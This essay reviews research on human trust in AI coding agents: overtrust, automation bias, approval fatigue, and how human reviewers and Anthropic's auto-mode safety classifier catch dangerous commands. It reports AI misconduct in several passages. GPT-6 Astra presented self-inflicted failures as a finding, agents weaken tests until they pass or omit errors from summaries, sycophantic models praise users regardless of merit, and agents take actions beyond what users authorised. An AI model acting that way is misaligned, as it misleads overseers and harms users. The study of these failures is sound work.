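Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in every 500 actions on average, and a hundred programmers each watch it take a hundred actions. About 82 of them will see nothing go wrong. The other 18 will see at least one disaster, which suggests a failure rate at least five times the true one. The observed rates average out to the true rate across the group, but each programmer sees only their own hundred actions. Most of them will therefore think the agent safer than it is, and a few will think it far more dangerous.

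A careful programmer could ask how high an agent's failure rate might be after 100 actions without a failure. One method is to find the rate at which a record this good would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so at 95 percent confidence she can rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. For n clean actions, the limit is roughly 3/n, so she would need about 1,500 to rule out a rate above one in 500.

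Even this assumes that every action could have destroyed something, but most of what a coding agent does, such as reading a file or running a test, couldn't. If only five of her hundred actions could have, she has five clean trials, and the same calculation allows a failure rate of up to 45 percent. She also has to notice a failure before it can lower her trust. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks, and during that time the model's record on such forms looked clean.

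In laboratory studies, people usually find out whether the machine was right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people used an automated aid to sort faulty products from sound ones and learned the right answer after each decision. In studies of this kind, people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones, as they should. A programmer using an agent doesn't learn the right answer after each step, and may first hear of a mistake from a customer.

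### What a good record does to attention

People tend to monitor a system less when they assume it is working, which researchers call complacency. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the programmer overlooks a deleted backup because no warning appeared. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's bad advice, as when the programmer approves a harmful command because the agent recommended it.

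Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving an agent can therefore make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes. The team may still be safer. If an agent errs 20 times in a thousand actions and its user catches half of the errors, 10 go uncorrected. If the agent errs only twice, at most 2 go uncorrected, even if the user has stopped checking. But a user who has stopped checking adds no safety, so an organisation that counts on that user's oversight is less protected than it thinks.

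Some of this inattention is sensible. If the programmer spends 30 seconds reading each action, and one in 500 is destructive, she spends more than four hours reading for each destructive action. That time is worth spending to protect live customer records, but probably not a throwaway copy. When the agent has a clean record, she tends to leave out the harm a destructive action could do when she weighs up whether to keep reading, so the time seems wasted. Approval fatigue then makes her less likely to recognise a destructive action even if she reads it.

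### Trust carried over from other tasks

Her agent's success with bugs is also weak evidence that it can plan an experiment or design a chart. If she treated all of these as one ability, her trust would have what Lee and See call low functional specificity. Benchmarks encourage the same mistake, especially when somebody combines them into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch's Jaeho Lee breaks these scores down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. A company that chose its coding agent by the overall score would have picked GPT-6 Astra, the weaker of the two at software engineering.

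A high score on the index doesn't guarantee acceptable work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on the index. Anyone who let either of those two do such work unchecked because of its score would have trusted it too much.

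*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Epoch graded each piece of work by the share of rubric items it met. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of their pieces had a human submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could process) too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A manager who trusted GPT-6 Astra because of its skill at mathematics would have received a confident report with a false conclusion.

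Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. Performance could differ even between similar tasks. Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts so regularly that Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. But when staff gave the same model many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, it included too much information to communicate anything well.

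The study measured models on one organisation's tasks, not the people who rely on them. It shows that carrying trust from one task to another would be a mistake, but it didn't measure how often people make that mistake. The evidence about people is more limited. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, and that an agent would follow its plan. They also relied on agents too much when they worked slightly outside their expertise, for instance in an unfamiliar programming language.

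### Following the robot

Trust can also be too high before any record exists, or despite a bad one. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 people do an ordinary task with a robot. Half of them saw it guide people badly. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms, and all 26 chose to follow the robot's instructions. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that the team had thought some people would trust the robot but "didn't expect 100 percent of people would".

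With only 26 people and no refusals, the clean-record calculation still allows a true refusal rate of up to about 11 percent. The experiment also compared a good robot with a bad one, so it doesn't show whether people in a smoky building would follow a uniformed stranger just as readily. The participants may have reasoned that a robot giving directions in a fire had been given that job for a reason. If so, they trusted its purpose, in Lee and See's terms, and discounted its performance.

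*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined how people respond to random advice from a robot. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images one after another, each for 650 milliseconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random.

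In a laboratory study of 135 people, participants reversed their identifications 58.3 percent of the time when the robot contradicted them. Their initial answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy after a disagreement was only 53.8 percent. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

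Participants would have had difficulty recognizing the random robot as faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might reasonably have done so. Two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time will disagree on about 40 percent of trials (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or roughly 5 of the 12 in the experiment. The random robot disagreed on 6, so participants could not have distinguished it from an equally skilled partner by counting disagreements.

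But a partner who is only equally skilled gives people no reason to change their answers more than half the time. People did so because they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they never learned whether either had been right. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also changed their answers more often. So the excess trust seems to have come from an assumption they brought with them, which nothing in the task could correct.

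The researchers say that the task resembles no real military procedure, and the participants weren't soldiers. No group had a human adviser, so the results don't show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

### Nine countries and one military academy

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

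People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they switched in at most about 46 percent of disagreements, less often than in Holbrook's experiments. They were not especially deferential to machines either. When the adviser had supposedly had extensive training, people switched most often for the human. They switched more for the AI only when the adviser was supposedly still in training.

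Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change their answer on an AI's advice. The estimate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpreted this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

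The differences are modest, and switching is an ambiguous measure because it includes following both good and bad advice. Someone who switches 16 percent of the time might be discerning or merely stubborn. One result suggests discernment among people with little confidence in their own ability. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70 percent.

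Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better calibrated. This is encouraging for armies, since critics of military AI often assume the opposite. But West Point selects its students as well as training them, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The two surveys were also nearly two years or more apart, and many people first used AI regularly in that time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training made the difference.

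An AI's influence can also persist after people stop using it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and followed it even when it was noticeably wrong. In one experiment, they kept making its errors at the same rate after the advice stopped, and extended them to ambiguous images. This would make overtrust harder to correct, because people who have learned the AI's mistakes will think they are right answers.

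### Fluency, confidence and flattery

A person's clear and confident explanation is a fair sign of competence, since it is hard to give one without knowing the subject. But a language model can write one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

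Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in a trivia tournament, where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents that other people had built. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence percentage and a short explanation, before settling on a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent wrongly answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Overall, when teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time.

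Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and checked which ones predicted that an answer was correct and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question predicted correctness well, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording. Only one feature, tying the answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the strongest predictors of both. These are correlations, so the features may not have caused the players' choices.

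Human likeness seems to matter less, at least for a visual task. Holbrook's online participants met one of three virtual robots. They reversed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine that had no human form, and 65.1 percent with a machine that only displayed its answers in a text box. Holbrook and colleagues expect a humanlike appearance to matter more in social tasks, such as judging somebody's intentions.

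Flattery is probably a larger influence on the users of language models. These models are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with and praise the user whatever the merits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which sycophantic models endorsed people's conduct more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted them more than less sycophantic ones. Agreement from such a model is very weak evidence that the user is right, because the model would have agreed anyway.

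People treat an agent's agreement as evidence that they are right. When Holbrook's robot agreed with participants, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random. Agreement did more harm in the trivia tournament. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its agents gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. Because one agent had agreed with it, the team trusted that agent too much and the other too little. A coding agent that praises a programmer's mistaken diagnosis could similarly keep her from believing a test that contradicts it.

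### Trusting too little

There is also plenty of evidence that people can trust machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for a pattern they found in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. According to the summary in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, such people prefer human judgement even when the algorithm does better on average. They judge a machine's visible errors more harshly than a person's. One would expect the same of the 18 programmers in a hundred who saw their agent do something destructive early on.

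Distrusting an automated system can be as deadly as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003 with Patriot missile batteries. Established practice was to rely on the automated settings, and errors in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

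People are also wary of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often denied that a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people aren't always aware of what influenced them, and Holbrook's participants also had to decide whether to kill. A likely reason the results differ is that the drone task depended on a fact people had half forgotten, whereas the dilemmas depended on values they already held.

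In experiments where people answer first and then see advice, relying too little on the advice is often more common than relying too much. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people judging hotel reviews mostly kept their own answers, even when the advice was right. The trivia teams also relied too little more often than too much, though they made far fewer errors of either kind. They missed a correct answer from an agent in 3.9 percent of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer of their own for an agent's wrong one in 1.7 percent. Over 1,440 decisions, that was roughly 22 missed answers and 10 abandoned ones.

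### When to expect which error

The trivia tournament is especially useful because the same players also had to trust agents whose answers they hadn't seen. Any player or agent could interrupt the tournament's other type of question and answer at once. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and its chance at the question. Teams could protect themselves only by muting an agent, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

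With this kind of delegation, too much trust was the more common error. Teams muted an agent later than the ideal moment in 73 percent of cases and earlier in 18 percent. The early mutings were bigger mistakes, silencing an agent about ten questions too soon in a twenty-question game. Gor and colleagues defined the ideal moment with hindsight, so lateness is partly unavoidable, because a team has to see some wrong answers before it has grounds to mute an agent. The players judged their agents with some care. They muted more on topics where the agents were weak, and eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents on. But when an agent acts before anyone has seen its answer, its first mistakes do damage before the team has any reason to distrust it.

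Which error to expect therefore depends partly on whether people see an answer before it takes effect. It also depends on how confident they are in their own answer. Participants who gave in to Holbrook's robot were initially about 49 percent confident, compared with 66 percent for those who didn't. In the aircraft survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answer on an AI's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Trivia teams that had no answer, or weren't confident in the one they had, adopted an agent's answer 96 percent of the time.

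Relying more on others when unsure makes sense, and it worked for the trivia teams, whose agents were right in 73 percent of those cases. But Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions on which people and machines tend to have different weaknesses. The habit is more dangerous when the same problems are hard for both, because people defer most when the agent is least reliable. An obscure fault in an old payment module could easily be such a problem.

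A coding agent in auto mode meets most of the conditions for overtrust. It acts before its user has formed a view, often on code she doesn't know well, and she may not learn for weeks whether it was right. Undertrust is more likely in the areas she knows best, where she has her own answer to defend, and after a failure she has seen firsthand. A programmer whose agent deletes a database table in her first week may go back to approving every test run by hand, while a colleague who was lucky enough to avoid such a failure with the same agent is turning off the approval prompts.

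## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they review its actions?

Going back to manual approval protects a programmer only if she notices the bad command when it appears. Shortly before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

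The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The classifier behind auto mode, which is the second model that reviews actions in the person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
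|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

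The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. Early in a session they refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 percent. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

### How far the result carries

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a programmer protecting her own customers' records might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and a plainly dangerous command is easier to catch than a subtle one. It is hard to say in which direction these differences change the result overall.

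Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment doesn't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. The 17 and 5 percent figures also come from different testers. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or how many testers had already answered 50 other prompts.

A bigger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap with an earlier test, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. In the same round of tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly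 be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that people can leave running, which are good reasons to want an independent replication. Still, the gap is too large for modest flaws in the study's design to explain. Even if real programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

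The company's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And if the safety systems flagged one mode's sessions more readily than the other's, these percentages would not show which mode causes more harm overall.

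### Fatigue and unreadable prompts

People who have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless, gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The testers' decline over a session looks like a case of this approval fatigue. But testers still missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, when the experiment had little time to tire them. They may have brought the habit of approving without paying attention from their ordinary work. Even so, the result suggests that shorter sessions alone would not make people good reviewers.

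Fatigue also leads people to get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve anything run through an interpreter such as Python. That is nearly as broad as approving everything, because an agent can do almost anything with a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

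Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button can turn an approval given out of fatigue into a permanent rule.

Even an attentive user sometimes can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the user can't know what that code does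 without opening the script and reading it.

People can do much better when they understand the requests and bad ones are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The actions were everyday ones, such as spending money or deleting something. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, slightly more than an automated reviewer did.

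These requests were easier to understand, and they also came in a short list where more than a third deserved a refusal, which gave people a reason to expect trouble. A programmer on her fortieth harmless command has no such reason. Yan's agent also did things the user hadn't asked for, whereas Anthropic's planted commands were recognisably dangerous in themselves. An automated reviewer that recognises danger well may therefore have less of an advantage in Yan's task.

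A third group in Yan's study set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133 by hand. Anticipatory oversight has the same problem, because its escalation triggers also end in a request to a person, which gives no protection if people nearly always approve.

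### Reviewing plans and reviewing actions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents, but only 3 percent of its permission requests. The 39 percent rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something new, rather than because they caught a mistake. Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users accepted, so these figures don't establish that moving human review from actions to plans would catch more mistakes.

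People may be better at judging an agent's plans than its commands. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction led the agent to take around ten actions. The programmer knows that customers should pay only once, so she can see whether a plan serves that purpose, but she may have no opinion on which of ten commands should come first.

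He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested user involvement in an agent's planning and in its execution with 248 people recruited online. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones, handled six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and planning a trip. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it began. Independently of that, half could approve, correct or replace each action as it came. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's original plan was flawed and three for which it was sound.

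Participants could not tell the flawed plans from the sound ones. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 percent of both kinds. Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement. Editing helped slightly with one flawed plan, which had combined two currency transactions into a single step, so that the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result on that task without editing, compared with 10 to 13 percent with it. But participants also edited the three sound plans, and on average made all three worse.

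Involvement in the actions helped more consistently than involvement in the plan, according to He and colleagues, though the improvement was clear in only one task. For the trip, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right 6 percent of the time when people left both the plan and the actions to it, compared with 23 percent when they could step in during the actions. People could recognise the wrong itinerary because it was a concrete choice that they could compare with the request. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust better calibrated, and involvement in both stages increased their mental workload.

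The participants were working on somebody else's tasks in an unfamiliar format. A programmer reviewing a plan for her own payment module may do better because she knows far more about what it should contain. The study is still evidence against relying on plan review instead of checking what the agent does. Even when the agent had a top-rated plan, it reached the wrong outcome in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a usable action.

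Plan review and action review therefore catch different mistakes. A misunderstanding of the goal is easiest to correct in the plan, before the agent has done anything. But a reviewer can't tell from a plan to "tidy the test database" that the agent will connect to the live one. A person or an automated check has to examine the action itself to catch that mistake.

Human review need not cover every action. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only those would check about 8 in every thousand calls. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise in advance, because a harmless-looking script can contain an irreversible step.

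### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The same February study found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor actively and save their attention for when something goes wrong.

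A less favourable reading is that they mostly stop looking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of steps uninterrupted, though this is weak evidence because most steps may need no interruption. The rise from 5 to 9 percent is also ambiguous. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she objected less often overall.

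Most interruptions are also not attempts to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more input from anyone. On its public interface, a human was involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67 percent for the most complex. This pattern fits both readings, since approving each step becomes impractical as tasks grow.

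In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found no sign that those who grant more autonomy make up for it by checking more carefully elsewhere. The researchers compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully. Greater autonomy was not associated with greater use of safeguards such as restricted access.

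Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among them, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because some effects of an action never appear in the code. If an agent reads a file of passwords and sends it elsewhere, the finished code may look perfect.

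Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found that the difference remained after they accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports collected at one time, so they can't show that experience made anyone less careful. Someone who approves actions without close review might also watch the output closely, as 57 percent said they did. But the survey makes it harder to assume that people who relax one check make up for it with another.

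### What developers do instead of watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers oversaw an agent by setting limits and standing instructions before a task, drafting plans with it, monitoring it while it worked, and reviewing the result afterwards. Monitoring was rare. Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed it.

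This may have been reasonable, because the developers split large jobs into small pieces that the agent finished quickly and they could then test. Intervening midway also tended to work badly. One developer found that once an agent went wrong, it did not recover, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Neither reason holds for long-running agents, because more can go wrong before they finish and starting over loses more work.

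Most of the checking therefore happened afterwards, and the developers used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

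Each shortcut saves time and usually works. But an agent can carry out a sound plan badly or weaken the tests until they pass, and its summary may leave out what went wrong.

The shortcuts varied with the stakes. One developer working on a large system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This resembles good resolution in trust, since the same people checked more where mistakes mattered more. The interviews can't show whether the extra checking caught more mistakes, because Dhanorkar and colleagues did not observe anyone at work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

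Several developers had trouble understanding code they hadn't written, and the more the agent wrote, the less they knew about what they were supposed to check. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening. The operator is then least prepared for the rare cases the machine cannot handle, which are usually the difficult ones.

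Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, declines in the short term. So does situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding the relevant facts about what is going on. A programmer who wrote the payment code knows which database it uses because she connected it. If an agent switched databases thirty steps ago while she was answering email, she may read its next command attentively and still misunderstand it. Better vigilance would not help her unless she could also find out what she missed.

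Skill declines more slowly. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine all of these effects in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. To oversee an agent reliably, a person needs attention, awareness of the situation, critical judgement and skill at the task.
2. Extended use of AI agents weakens each of these.
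3. Current agents are designed to finish tasks quickly and smoothly, and do little to counteract the weakening.

If all three are right, human oversight becomes less reliable the longer an organisation depends on it. Mitchell and her co-authors add that training could make this worse. Developers often train and judge models by whether people approve of the results. Tired reviewers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without careful checking. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

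The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third largely describes current products. Most of the disagreement is about the second, for which the evidence is uneven. The testers' fall from 17 to 5 percent supports that premise for attention within one session, but attention can recover overnight. For critical thinking, the paper relies partly on people's own reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how well people oversee an agent. The paper's evidence on developers' shortcuts comes from the Microsoft interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

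The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28 to 22 percent. Working with the AI may have made the doctors less observant without it, but the study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload could also have contributed. A programmer who delegates a whole job to an agent gets less practice than these doctors, who still did the examinations themselves, so she might lose more skill, but the researchers did not test this.

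Mitchell and her co-authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to keep up with. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The developers who split their tasks into testable pieces had adapted by arranging the work so that it required less vigilance, though they hadn't found a way to stay familiar with code they no longer wrote.

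It also matters which skills people lose. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that people who understood the task did better when the agent ran into trouble. Among troubled sessions, 15 percent of those with apparent experts ended in verified success, compared with 4 percent of those with novices. But people outside software reached verified success in 29 percent of sessions that produced code, almost as often as software professionals, who did so in 34 percent. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can apparently direct an agent without being able to program. Losing the ability to write code might therefore do less damage than losing an understanding of what the code is for. However, these figures measure success at a task, not whether people catch dangerous commands, which might still require a programmer's skills.

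### A classifier in the reviewer's place

An employer that wants safety above all could take the August experiment as a reason to let the classifier review commands. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, also uses a classifier for this. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it checks, and the agent then usually finds another way without involving the user. Whether people keep control under this arrangement depends on what the classifier responds to and who understands it.

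The tracking condition requires the system to respond to a command's danger, and in the experiment it did so far more often when the classifier reviewed commands than when the testers did. The system also has to respond to what the user wants, which the classifier must infer from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Users can also specify which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make.

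In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. If the user had read a permission prompt for that action, she would have known at once that she hadn't meant to allow it. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

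A programmer can meet the tracing condition without approving any commands if she knows roughly what the classifier misses, sets its rules for her own systems and accepts responsibility for the consequences. She would then exercise control in advance, as Wood's commander does. But when a company makes the classifier the default, many users will never have made that choice. They may assume that it catches everything, which is the same overtrust as before, now placed in the classifier. Their employer can prevent this by assigning someone to learn the classifier's limits and set its rules.

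Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is sensible, because an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions needs a person's attention. But the user may not have looked at the session for two hours, and she now has to judge the hardest case in it. She has more reason to read this prompt than the agent's fortieth request to run a test, and she can still refuse. To decide well, she needs to find out quickly what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier stopped it.

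## Which displays, explanations and training keep trust calibrated?

A programmer who returns to a stalled session has to decide whether to approve a blocked command that she knows little about. The tool could show her how confident the agent is, explain the command, or make her wait before she can approve it. Her employer could train her, or show her how often the agent has been right about such commands. Any of these measures might only make her more or less willing to approve commands in general. A measure is more useful if it improves discrimination, her ability to tell the agent's right outputs from its wrong ones.

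### Confidence displays

A confidence display puts a percentage next to each answer, so that people can follow the AI when the number is high and check its work when the number is low. This works only if the number is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if people know how to read it. Language models tend to be overconfident, so someone who takes their numbers at face value will trust the models too much. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this overconfidence.

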